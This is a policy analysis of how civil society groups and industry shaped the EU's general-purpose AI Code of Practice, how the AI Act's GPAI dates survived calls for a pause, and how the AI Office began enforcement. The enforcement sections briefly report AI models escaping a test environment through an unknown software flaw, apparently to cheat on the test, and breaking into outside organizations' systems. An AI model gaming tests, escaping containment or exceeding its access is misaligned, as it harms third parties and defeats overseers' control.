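Participants had little time to comment on the long drafts. The first draft was 36 pages, and they had two weeks to respond. The second was 66 pages, and comments were due soon after the Christmas holidays. They had 19 days for the third. According to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), even some groups that praised the openness of the process thought its speed and technical difficulty were barriers.

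The chairs indicated where comments would be most useful. *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* contains boxes of questions on points they hadn't settled, such as when outside testing is appropriate and who counts as a suitable tester. A two-person organization could answer the questions it knew something about and skip the rest.

The chairs warned in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that an unchanged passage "does not indicate permanence", since they might not have dealt with it yet. A group that liked a measure therefore had to defend it in every round. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the chairs received 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second.

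### Five demands in four texts

The table gives the wording on five civil society demands at each stage. Copyright has two rows because the measures on datasets and on pirate websites changed differently.

| Demand | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights on the mandatory risk list | "Large-scale discrimination" is on the list; providers "may identify" other risks to rights | "Large-scale, illegal discrimination" is on the list; providers "commit to considering" other risks to rights | Discrimination joins the risks "for potential consideration" | Providers must look for risks to fundamental rights, then decide which are systemic |
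| Child abuse material and intimate images | An open question to participants | Providers "commit to considering" both | Both are "for potential consideration" | Both are examples of risks that providers must look for |
| External evaluation before release | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | Only where the provider can't show that the model adds no risk, or lacks the expertise to test it | Compulsory "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe" | Compulsory unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or the provider can't find testers |
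| Public transparency | Providers publish their framework and their report on each model, with redactions | Providers publish both "or similar documents", such as model cards | Providers publish information "where necessary" for assessing and mitigating systemic risks | Providers publish summaries, under a similar condition |
| Copyright: datasets from third parties | "Reasonable copyright due diligence" before a contract | "Reasonable and proportionate efforts" to check compliance, with random samples if assurances are lacking | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about how others crawled the web | No measure |
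| Copyright: pirate websites | Crawlers avoid "pirated sources", such as sites on a Commission watch list | Crawlers avoid "widely known" piracy sites | Crawlers avoid sites that European courts or public authorities recognize as pirate sites | Much the same test |

### How large-scale discrimination became optional

The first draft listed six risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk would have to assess. Safety groups worried about five of them: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research and manipulation. The sixth was large-scale illegal discrimination. The second draft kept it and explained that it concerned developers because a biased model could pass the same illegal pattern on to many products.

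Rights groups wanted more risks to count as systemic. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) asked the chairs to recognize "fundamental rights violations at scale" as a systemic risk, and repeated the request in its comments on the second draft. The first draft had already divided risks into compulsory and optional ones, though Corporate Europe Observatory blames the second draft for this division. The first draft used weaker language, saying that providers "may identify" risks beyond the list, whereas the second would have required them to consider some.

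In confidential papers to member states, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which saw the papers, conclude that the two companies coordinated their positions. That is the most likely explanation, though both could have copied a trade association's text. In its own confidential paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The watchdogs do not report that Meta made the same request about discrimination.

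As Google and Microsoft had asked, the chairs wrote in the third draft that a provider would have to assess discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 asked, "But what is foreseeable?" She expected providers to decide that for themselves.

The chairs' stated reason was that such risks are "better addressed" elsewhere, for instance under the EU's data protection law, the Digital Services Act or the AI Act's own rules on finished products. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group with a European office, quotes this reason in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). CDT also published *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen with 16 signatories. The letter responds to three arguments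 for the change.

The chairs had explained that they wanted to make compliance easy by using a kind of safety framework that many companies already had. The signatories replied that only one of the company frameworks the chairs cited made a serious attempt to cover human rights and child abuse content, and that Meta's and Google's left out discrimination. This is a good reply, because a code that includes only the risks companies already assess in effect lets the companies choose which risks it covers.

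The chairs also thought that risks to rights arise more clearly in finished products than in the models behind them. They were partly right, since the Act already requires the seller of a hiring tool to test it for bias. But the seller can't retrain the model, so only the developer can do much about prejudice in the model itself. CDT cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but showed more hidden prejudice against its speakers.

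The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. This was the chairs' best argument, because even a small, less capable model can discriminate. The signatories answered that under Article 51 a model can also count as having systemic risk because of its impact. That answer is weak because Article 51 determines which models the rules cover, not which of their risks are systemic. The dialect research would have been a stronger reply, since it suggests that some prejudice grows with capability. The definition also lists fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can harm, so lawmakers must have expected some risks to rights to qualify.

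The lobby papers may not have caused the whole change. In December the chairs had already published the criteria they later used against discrimination, including whether a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities and whether a provider can assess it at the level of the model. The AI Office had also added a note that the risk list might fit better in its own guidelines. The chairs could therefore have made the change without pressure from the companies, but the published texts don't show whether they would have.

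### Child abuse material and intimate images

The first draft asked participants how the code should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without the subject's consent. The second draft partly answered the question. Providers would commit to considering both kinds of material when they looked for further systemic risks, and would have to document for the AI Office any methods they used to deal with such material in their training data.

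As with bias, only the developer can deal with the problem at its source, in this case by removing abusive pictures from the training data. The signatories of the joint letter likewise linked these risks to how developers train and fine-tune a model.

After the third draft moved both subjects to the optional appendix, the signatories quoted an international scientific report on AI safety, which listed both kinds of material among harms that are "already well established". Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the code's working group on technical mitigation, had also chaired that report, and his vice-chair in the working group, Daniel Privitera, had been the report's lead writer. The signatories could therefore say that the draft departed from an international consensus that two of the draft's own authors had helped to set out.

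They also cited a list of hazards from MLCommons, an engineering consortium, as proof that companies can identify such risks in practice. This addressed the chairs' concern about whether providers could assess a risk.

### What members of Parliament won back

On 25 March, people who had negotiated the AI Act, including eight current and former members of the European Parliament and a representative of the Spanish presidency, protested to Virkkunen in their own letter. According to the joint letter, they rejected the narrow reading of the definition. They argued that a systemic risk is significant because of its reach or its foreseeable harm, and that the drafters did not need to narrow the term further.

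The final text met some of their demands. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories must now compile a list of possible systemic risks from set types, including risks to fundamental rights. They then analyse the list and decide which risks are systemic. The examples they must draw on include child abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and discrimination.

The chairs also answered part of the argument about models and products. In the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognize that they should consider the software that others may build their model into, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. A provider therefore can't dismiss a risk just because it would appear in someone else's product.

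The result for discrimination is still weaker than in the first two drafts, which required every provider to treat it as a systemic risk. A provider must now consider it but may conclude that its own model poses no systemic risk of that kind, so Van der Geest's question about who decides still applies. Only the four risks that the safety groups cared about most are compulsory whatever the provider concludes.

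It is hard to establish how much of this the members of Parliament achieved. They wanted much the same as the joint letter's signatories, and the chairs made the changes after the last round of comments had closed. But the members were better placed than a non-profit, because they had negotiated the definition the chairs were interpreting and Parliament could keep asking about it. Parliament had set up a special committee to follow the Act's implementation, as Nemitz and Oueslati pointed out in June. The members didn't get everything they wanted, and in July some complained about other things that had disappeared at the last minute.

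### Safety groups and rights groups

Two of the six policy research organizations, The Future Society and Pour Demain, signed the joint letter alongside Article 19, the European Writers' Council and the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation. The Future of Life Institute, SaferAI, Interface and the Centre for Future Generations did not. This is poor evidence that they disagreed with it, since nobody outside knows who was asked to sign or who was too busy to reply before the deadline. There is no sign that any of the six asked for discrimination to be removed from the list. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute had included discrimination among the four systemic risks in his survey of experts.

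The groups differed mainly in what they stood to lose. Every version of the code made it compulsory to assess the risks of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, so a safety group could spend the two-week comment period on testing and thresholds. A rights group first had to argue that its subject belonged in the chapter. The third draft therefore affected the two kinds of group very differently, even where they agreed on what a good code would contain.

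The design of the chapter made this worse, because its rules work best for a danger that increases with a measurable capability, such as skill at hacking. A provider can then set a limit and test whether a model has passed it. The second draft described discrimination as arising from a model's "propensities", or tendencies. No test score marks the point at which a model becomes dangerously biased, and a highly capable model may be more or less biased than a simple one. Rights groups would have needed to propose a way to assess discrimination that fitted the chapter, or persuade the chairs to add a different method.

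Companies also disagreed about the list. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used its comments, *EU AI Act*, to repeat a complaint about the selected risks that it had been making since the first draft. It welcomed regular updates to the code because they would let companies focus on more immediate concerns instead of predicting technology years ahead. On that point it was closer to many rights groups than to the safety groups.

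Safety groups and rights groups had good reason to support each other on outside testing. As the joint letter explained, outside testers would look only at risks the provider had identified. If discrimination wasn't on the provider's list, even an excellent tester might never examine it. Rights groups therefore needed both a strict testing rule and a broad list of risks, while safety groups could benefit from the rule alone.

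### External evaluation

Outside testing is the only one of the five demands on which the third draft moved closer to civil society's position. The chairs said in December that some participants had found the first draft's requirement too weak, while others wanted it to be entirely voluntary. Providers feared that the requirement would become a system of official approval before release, and said there were too few qualified testers.

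The second draft was a compromise that made it easy for providers to avoid outside assessment. They needed outside assessors only for certain risks, chiefly those for which they couldn't show that the model was at least as safe as models already on the EU market. If they looked in good faith and found no qualified assessor, they could rely on their own staff. They could also reject an assessor's recommendations if they recorded the disagreement in their report.

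Industry objections continued in *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, the unsigned paper in the German lobby register. The paper warned that compulsory outside assessment could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks. It recommended "independent testing" instead but did not explain how that would differ from compulsory outside assessment.

In March the chairs reversed the default, so that a provider would have to obtain an outside assessment unless it could show that the model was safe enough without one. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, welcomed this because it made it harder for providers to exempt themselves. WITNESS criticized the same draft for "a retreat from default third‑party evaluation". Marcus was right if the March draft is compared with the second. WITNESS's complaint makes more sense if it is compared with the first, which asked for sufficient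 independent testing and had no comparable list of exemptions, though its wording was so vague that a provider might have satisfied it with very little testing.

Corporate Europe Observatory says that obligations generally became encouragements between the second and third drafts. That is mostly fair, but it leaves out this change, which went against what the industry had asked for.

Interface and The Future Society published their joint proposal early enough in this round for participants to use it in their own comments. Like Pour Demain's March paper on testers' access, the proposal addressed a measure that the chairs had just strengthened and that companies could still try to weaken before July.

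Testing after release caused much less trouble. Few respondents had objected to it in the first draft, so the chairs used the second to add detail, including a legal safe harbour for researchers who test a model in good faith. A version of this protection survived into the final code. It probably helped that the measure couldn't delay a release.

### Public transparency

In every round, the code moved further from what civil society wanted on publication. Under the first draft, providers would have published their safety framework and their report on each model, leaving out only dangerous details and sensitive business information. Providers replied that publishing the reports was "overly burdensome" and went beyond the Act. In the second draft, the chairs let them publish a model card instead, noting that developers typically publish one anyway.

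In its comments on that draft, CAIDP asked for providers' risk assessments to be public. The lobby-register paper called the transparency requirements excessive and a security risk, and argued that drafting a report every six months would keep essential staff from their work. The third draft then required publication only where necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risks. That condition is vague, and providers are the first to decide whether it is met.

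CAIDP exaggerated when it said that the third draft required providers to disclose only their "contact details" and made everything else optional. That may be true of what providers had to tell the public about an ordinary model, but they still had to give documentation to companies building on the model and, on request, to the AI Office. A regulator may need that documentation more than the public does, but without it researchers and journalists could not check whether the regulator had done its job.

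BEUC was more selective. In its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025), it acknowledged that the final version was unlikely to change much and concentrated on transparency and the risk list. It thanked the chairs for their openness and for the civil society workshop on 24 March, which others had found too late to be useful. It also credited them with a small improvement, a rule that providers keep their documentation form for ten years after withdrawing a model. BEUC got some of what it wanted on the risk list, but the final chapter is about as weak on publication as the draft BEUC had criticized.

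The Future Society published recommendations on the third draft as well. It says these recommendations, titled *Closing the Gap*, identify improvements in five areas. In the same round, Toni Lorente of The Future Society signed the joint letter on rights, and a colleague, Amin Oueslati, co-wrote the case for outside assessment.

### Copyright

BusinessEurope told a Swedish ministry that copyright was the "make or break" chapter of the code. The dispute over third-party datasets shows why, because a developer can acquire a great deal of copyrighted material through them.

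Suppose a company wants to train a model on a ready-made dataset that includes pirated books. Under the first draft, it would carry out reasonable checks before signing a contract for the data. Under the second draft, it would ask the supplier for assurances and consider whether they were plausible. If it couldn't get good enough assurances, for instance because the dataset was public, it would examine random samples.

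Google and Microsoft argued that this would "reverse the burden of proof in relation to copyright law". They exaggerated, since the draft said expressly that companies did not have to check every work. But they had a practical point, because a page of text seldom comes with a record of who owns it and how the collector got it. Checking a sample can therefore reveal obvious piracy without showing that the rest is lawful.

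The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reduced the duty to finding out whether others had used crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what automated programs should not copy. A collection of pirated books might pass this check, because it doesn't cover whether anyone had permission to copy the books. The final code has no such measure. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, counts five copyright measures in it, one fewer than in the third draft. Copyright law still applies to the collection, but a signatory can follow the code without checking the collection.

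Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* notes that creators also lost part of their right to complain, because the second draft covered complaints about unauthorized use of a person's work and the third covered only breaches of the code's copyright section. The law firm warns companies that the legal duty to respect an opt-out is absolute, so a developer that made only the "best efforts" the code required could still break the law.

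*Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, by the Swedish rightsholders' organization Rättighetsalliansen, objected that companies could crawl any pirate site that no court or authority had recognized as one. The text did allow this. Companies could program the rule into a crawler, but it left rightsholders unprotected against each new site until a court or authority recognized it as a pirate site, and court cases take a long time.

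Other readers saw some improvement. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* suggested that a ban on circumventing paywalls might be better than the earlier, vaguer duty to ensure lawful access. COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain and users' rights, called the draft "a mixed bag" in its *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) and criticized it most for the loss of transparency. COMMUNIA and the authors' organizations disagree about how much copyright should restrict, but both wanted to know what companies had copied.

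The third draft kept the prohibition on copyright-infringing uses of a model, except for open-source models. Corporate Europe Observatory mistakenly writes that this prohibition became a duty to make reasonable efforts against infringing output. The chairs had softened a separate commitment to prevent overfitting, which here means that a model memorizes its training material closely enough to reproduce it. They changed "best efforts" to prevent overfitting to "reasonable efforts" to mitigate it. The final code is firmer than the third draft and requires technical safeguards against infringing output.

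### Which comments lasted

Specific requests seem to have done better than general ones. Google and Microsoft asked the chairs to move one named risk from one list to another. Interface and The Future Society proposed a search of a specific length, and the final code includes a search of that length. But suggested replacement wording was not always adopted. CAIDP counted 30 uses of "are encouraged" in the second draft and later proposed replacing it with "commit to". In March the chairs made the opposite change in at least one measure, replacing providers' commitment to publish a summary of their copyright policy with wording that only "encouraged" them to do so.

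Proposals also did better when they had a basis in the Act, but not always. Providers could say that publishing model reports went beyond the law, because Article 55 does not require it. The chairs could support independent external testing by citing Recital 114, which mentions it as one option. Whistleblower protection shrank even though Article 87 expressly applies the EU's whistleblower directive. The second draft of the code set out the directive's main requirements in detail, the third had only a short promise not to retaliate, and the final chapter has even less. Drafters may have thought it unnecessary to repeat a duty that companies already had under another law, which was also their argument about discrimination.

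Measures based on what companies already did were accepted most easily. The chairs used "established practice" as one of their criteria for choosing risks, and Marcus thought the third draft largely drew on the companies' existing safety practices. That could mean the chairs valued experience, or that companies don't lobby against what they already do. The rules on dividing responsibility inside a company are an exception, since Campos found them further from common practice than anything else in the final chapter.

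The best evidence of why the code changed is in the second draft, where the chairs added boxes explaining their changes. In at least four of them, they described changes that met concerns raised by providers. One concern was that sending a report to the AI Office before release would amount to asking for permission, so the chairs made the report due at the time of release. They do not appear to have published anything as detailed about the changes they made between March and July, when they put fundamental rights back in the text and removed the measure on third-party datasets. Few of the 690 responses to the first two drafts are public. A sentence that one organization seems to have gotten into the code may also have been in dozens of other submissions, and some of the comments that persuaded the chairs may never have been published.

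## Defending the timetable against calls for a pause

In the spring of 2025, while the chairs were still revising the code, opponents of the rules began asking for more time instead of different wording. Under the AI Act, the duties for GPAI models would start on 2 August 2025, and most rules for high-risk systems a year later. Supporters of the Act now had to defend these dates, which is usually easier in EU politics than changing them, because a change requires Parliament and the Council to pass another law. The GPAI dates were kept, but the high-risk dates were eventually postponed.

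### Who wanted a delay

The US government went furthest. In April 2025 its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the code as it then stood, according to The Star's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025). Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* reported that the mission called the code "excessively burdensome" and wanted it withdrawn. Withdrawing the code would not have changed any deadline. Providers would still have had to comply with Articles 53 and 55 from August, but with no agreed way to show that they did, so American companies had little to gain from a withdrawal. An EU official told Euronews (2025) that those companies were still "very proactive" about the code.

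Some member states also wanted more time. The law firm Pinsent Masons described proposals by the Polish government, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, that included a possible "stop the clock" law. The EU had just used one to postpone its rules on sustainability reporting and due diligence. Anyone who wanted a delay could cite it as a precedent for Parliament and the Council changing the dates first and debating the content later.

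In early July, leaders of European companies asked in an open letter for a two-year pause to the rules for both GPAI models and high-risk systems. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group led by the investment firm General Catalyst, lists 58 signatories, including the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and TotalEnergies and several start-up and AI associations. They argued that standards and guidelines were unfinished, the code was late, and EU rules were "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex". They said a pause would also leave time to simplify the rules and reassure investors. They didn't estimate what compliance would cost or how much a pause would save.

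Few of the signatories train general-purpose models. Mistral and Black Forest Labs do, and both have since signed the code. Most of the others build or use finished systems, so the duties on model providers would mainly have helped them, by requiring their suppliers to hand over information about the models. Delaying those duties would have left companies such as airlines and insurers with less information about what they were buying.

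### Testing the arguments on each set of rules

The best argument for delaying the high-risk rules was that the standards weren't ready. A company selling a hiring tool knew in 2025 that it would have to test for bias, but not which tests an authority would accept. Harmonised standards were supposed to settle this and give the company a presumption of conformity. If they came out only in the summer of 2026, as a journalist told the Commission at a July 2025 briefing, the company would have had a few weeks to redesign its product.

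This argument hardly applied to GPAI models. Nobody expected a standard for them soon, and the Act had provided for the code to fill the gap.

The late code, by contrast, affected only GPAI providers. When the company leaders wrote, the duties were about a month away and the final text wasn't public, so the complaint was fair. It became much weaker on 10 July, when the Commission published the code. Providers then had 23 days until their duties began, too little time to build a risk-management system from scratch, but almost 13 months before the Commission could fine them.

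Unclear costs are a more serious problem for the high-risk rules than for the GPAI rules, because the high-risk rules apply to any firm that sells software for hiring or lending, including small firms. The strictest GPAI duties fall on a handful of developers, most of them rich. Overlap between laws is also mainly a problem for high-risk systems. Makers of medical devices that contain AI already have to comply with medical device law, but the EU had no earlier product law for language models.

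The high-risk rules also depend on national authorities, and most governments were late setting them up. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their market surveillance contact point, according to parliamentary figures cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The GPAI rules avoid this problem because the AI Office enforces them itself.

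### How civil society replied

On 9 July, the day before the code came out, 52 experts, academics and organizations wrote to the Commission to oppose any delay, according to *Open letter* (2025) from the European Digital Rights network (EDRi). EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) responds to the argument about standards by blaming industry, whose representatives it calls "those mainly responsible for delaying this process". It also complains that the Commission hadn't set up the Advisory Forum, through which the Act gives civil society a formal say in how the law works.

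Agence Europe's *NGOs and civil society urge European Commission not to postpone implementation* reported that 31 non-profits, including EDRi and Article 19, made a similar request in a letter to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen on 23 September. A coalition letter on the website of epicenter.works, an Austrian digital rights group, argued that talk of a delay had helped stall national implementation, because people feared that their work would be wasted if the law changed. The authorities' lateness then became another reason to postpone the law.

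If industry is to blame for the missing standards, that is a good reason not to reward it with a delay. But it doesn't help a small company that never sat on a standards committee and still has to guess which tests will satisfy an inspector. The signatories of the epicenter.works letter had a better answer when they asked the Commission to take "alternative measures". The Act allows the Commission to write common specifications itself if the standards bodies fail to produce what is needed. Writing them would have been a lot of work, but it would have dealt with the companies' uncertainty without postponing anybody's protection.

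Rights groups led these replies, probably because the high-risk rules cover the uses of AI they worry about most, such as policing and welfare. The Future Society, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Pour Demain said much less publicly about the pause in 2025. The Future Society's closest statement was the June article by Nemitz and Oueslati, who warned against letting American companies trade their signatures for concessions. FLI had argued in 2023 that Europe's place in AI depended more on investment, computing power and talent than on regulation. That argument is also a response to the company leaders, although FLI wrote it for the trilogues.

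Pour Demain made a stronger case for the timetable in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company decided not to release it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, Jimmy Farrell compared Britain with the EU. The British AI Security Institute published thorough tests of the model within six days, but only because Anthropic cooperated. The EU had less technical expertise, but its law covered such risks throughout a model's life. Farrell wanted to combine that law with expertise like Britain's.

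Anthropic briefed the Commission about Mythos voluntarily, but a less cooperative company could have refused in April. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen told Parliament that requests for information and access would "become mandatory" in August. This is a good argument for keeping the enforcement date, but only for GPAI models.

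### The Commission's refusal

The Commission rejected calls for a pause on 4 July 2025. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters, "There is no grace period. There is no pause." He was responding to pressure from companies and several EU countries (Foo, 2025, *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*).

The full exchange, in the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), was less firm. Regnier's reason was that the Commission had to enforce deadlines adopted by Parliament and the Council. But the Commission can always propose to change a law, and in the same answer he mentioned a simplification package later that year. He was also willing to discuss when signatories would have to start applying the code, perhaps at the end of 2025. "No grace period" was also an odd description of the rules for GPAI models, since the Act itself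 delayed fines for a year.

Another reporter asked about an interview in which, the reporter said, Virkkunen had suggested giving companies a year to comply once the standards were ready. If the standards came out in the summer of 2026, companies would have until the summer of 2027. Regnier did not deny it. He answered that standards help "especially and essentially" with the high-risk provisions, which suggested that those were the rules the Commission might postpone.

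In September another official, Yvo Volman, told Parliament's civil liberties committee that an "overall moratorium" was not under consideration, according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). Two months later, the Commission proposed a partial moratorium.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025 consisted of two proposals, one on the AI Act and one on data laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation. The first proposed postponing the high-risk rules but did not change when GPAI enforcement would start.

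It also contained changes unrelated to dates. *Standing up for safeguards* (2026), a briefing for donors by the European AI Fund, which supports rights groups, lists several. A company that judged its own system not to be high-risk would no longer have to list it in a public database, so outsiders couldn't check which systems companies had exempted from the rules. Developers could use sensitive data, such as people's religion, more freely to look for bias. Companies with fewer than 750 employees would get some of the relief the Act had reserved for smaller firms.

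The fund warned that this last change would make public safeguards "meaningless in practice", because most AI firms in the EU would face lighter rules. That is an exaggeration for GPAI models, since the largest developers are far above the limit. The fund's complaint about workload is easier to accept, because small organizations had to analyse 300 pages of technical proposals and defend provisions they had already won. By March 2026 the fund expected Parliament to keep the duty to register but loosen it.

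Negotiations between Parliament and the Council broke down in April 2026 over machinery and medical devices. The centre-right in Parliament, backed by Germany, wanted such products to follow their own sectoral laws instead of the AI Act, but the centre-left and several governments refused. Germany's Chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted the change, while his Social Democratic coalition partners wrote to their European colleagues urging them to oppose any weakening of the Act.

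Without an agreement, the high-risk rules would have started on 2 August 2026, before many authorities and standards were in place. The deadline helped both sides settle. Parliament adopted its final position in June, and the amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old date.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the amending law |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of GPAI providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
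| Commission can enforce the GPAI duties, including with fines | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| GPAI models on the market before August 2025 must comply | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market; unchanged for new ones |
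| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |

The company leaders had asked for a two-year pause. They got a delay of 16 months for stand-alone high-risk systems and a year for AI in regulated products, but no delay for GPAI models.

Reopening the Act also made it stricter in one respect. During the negotiations, a scandal broke out over sexualized images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, and lawmakers used the amending law to ban systems that make such images. Many of the rights groups that had opposed reopening the Act could welcome this result.

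### Why the GPAI dates survived

The letters from civil society probably weren't decisive. The coalitions defended both sets of dates, but the EU still postponed the high-risk rules, which many of their members cared about more. The difference more likely lay in the rules themselves.

A pause was also hard to enact in July 2025 because the GPAI duties were only a month away. The amending law later took eight months from proposal to entry into force. Parliament and the Council can move faster than that, but they were unlikely to finish in four weeks in midsummer. By November the duties already applied. The Commission could still have proposed postponing the fines, but the lack of a code was no longer a reason to do so, and most of the large providers, which had the most at stake, had signed the code.

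Events in 2026 made the GPAI rules more popular, but most came too late to explain the decision. The Commission had left the GPAI dates unchanged five months before Mythos. Mythos may have discouraged anyone who wanted to reopen the dates that spring, when Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the reported disagreement in April was about industrial products. In July, more than a month after Parliament's vote, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. This affected how the AI Office used its powers but came too late to affect whether it got them.

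Some lobbyists continued to call for a pause. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2603310073*, a 2026 paper in the German parliament's lobby register, recommended one, along with a legal mandate requiring the AI Office to enforce the Act "in the spirit of innovation". The second request was sensible because companies can benefit from a gentler regulator even if they can't postpone enforcement.

### The AI Office gets to work

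Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers, evaluate their models, order corrections and take a model off the market. Stan (2026) pointed out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a provider can be fined just for ignoring a request for information.

The office also opened three channels for outside reports, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). They are for complaints about AI systems that the office supervises, confidential reports from whistleblowers, and complaints from companies that build on another provider's model and think that provider has broken the rules. The confidential channel partly makes up for the code's weak text on whistleblowers, but it doesn't protect employees whose bosses work out who made the report.

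The AI Office has a small staff for this work. Virkkunen told Parliament in the spring that it employed more than 140 people, with over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit's size at 36. The code's drafters expected the Safety and Security chapter to cover 5 to 15 providers at a time, so 40 people would mean roughly three to eight for each provider. That is enough to read reports and ask good questions, but probably not to repeat a company's tests on every new model, so the office will have to rely on outside evaluators and on what the companies tell it.

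The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. He had found the office very cooperative before August, but it now expected companies to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the code or found another way to comply.

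### OpenAI and Anthropic

After the summer's incidents, the office soon had more specific questions to ask. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, apparently to cheat on the test they were taking. An Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies.

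Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites the Euronews story. This is the clearest benefit of the EU keeping its date. In April the Commission had depended on what Anthropic chose to tell it about Mythos, but by October it could demand a better answer if the first was incomplete.

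According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said in October that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Interface and Pour Demain had concentrated on external evaluation while the chairs were drafting the code.

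The Act may not cover these incidents. Lawyers point out that it generally exempts research and testing done before a model's release, and the models escaped during tests. The exemption makes sense for an experiment that stays inside a laboratory, but it is much harder to defend once a model has broken into another company's computers. It may also not apply in every case. One of the OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship, and if Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI would have difficulty calling the test pre-release. Both companies have also signed the code, which requires them to manage risks during development as well as afterwards.

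### Calls for fuller enforcement

Politicians from different parties thought the AI Office was too slow. Brando Benifei, Parliament's co-rapporteur on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post. Axel Voss said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Voss had not always supported stricter rules; in 2023 he resisted classifying chatbots as high-risk. Hungary proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*).

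In November The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French AI safety organization CeSIA joined two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell in writing to the heads of EU governments. They wanted the Commission to follow up its information requests, where necessary, with the rest of its powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also asked the EU to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

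Their most practical demand was that the EU be able to check what providers tell it, including how much compute they used. The strictest duties depend on the compute threshold, but developers of closed models often don't publish the figures needed to estimate compute, so the AI Office mostly has to rely on what they report.

In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) supported most of the Commission's draft procedure for cases about AI systems but asked for better protection for third parties that give the Commission information. A small company that depends on a large developer's model probably won't use the complaints channel the AI Office opened for it if it fears retaliation.

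After the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, Lena-Maria Böswald of Interface recommended that the Commission's AI Office and the officials enforcing that law connect their risk assessments.

Civil society also has more formal access than it had in 2025. The Commission had not set up the Advisory Forum by the spring of 2026, when 35 organizations and researchers asked for a timeline. The forum held its second meeting on 16 November and elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology as one of its two co-chairs. Nicolas Moës, who led The Future Society while the chairs were drafting the code, is now vice-chair of the Scientific Panel, whose independent experts advise the AI Office on GPAI models.

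## Disclosing and examining money and personal ties

By late 2026, several people who had worked for these organizations were advising or working in the AI Office, so it matters more who paid for the organizations' work. Much of the evidence is public but scattered across several registers that record different things.

### How to read an entry in the EU register

The EU Transparency Register is a public database of organizations that try to influence EU decisions. It lists the interests each organization represents and the resources it uses. Anyone who thinks an organization has broken the rules can file a complaint.

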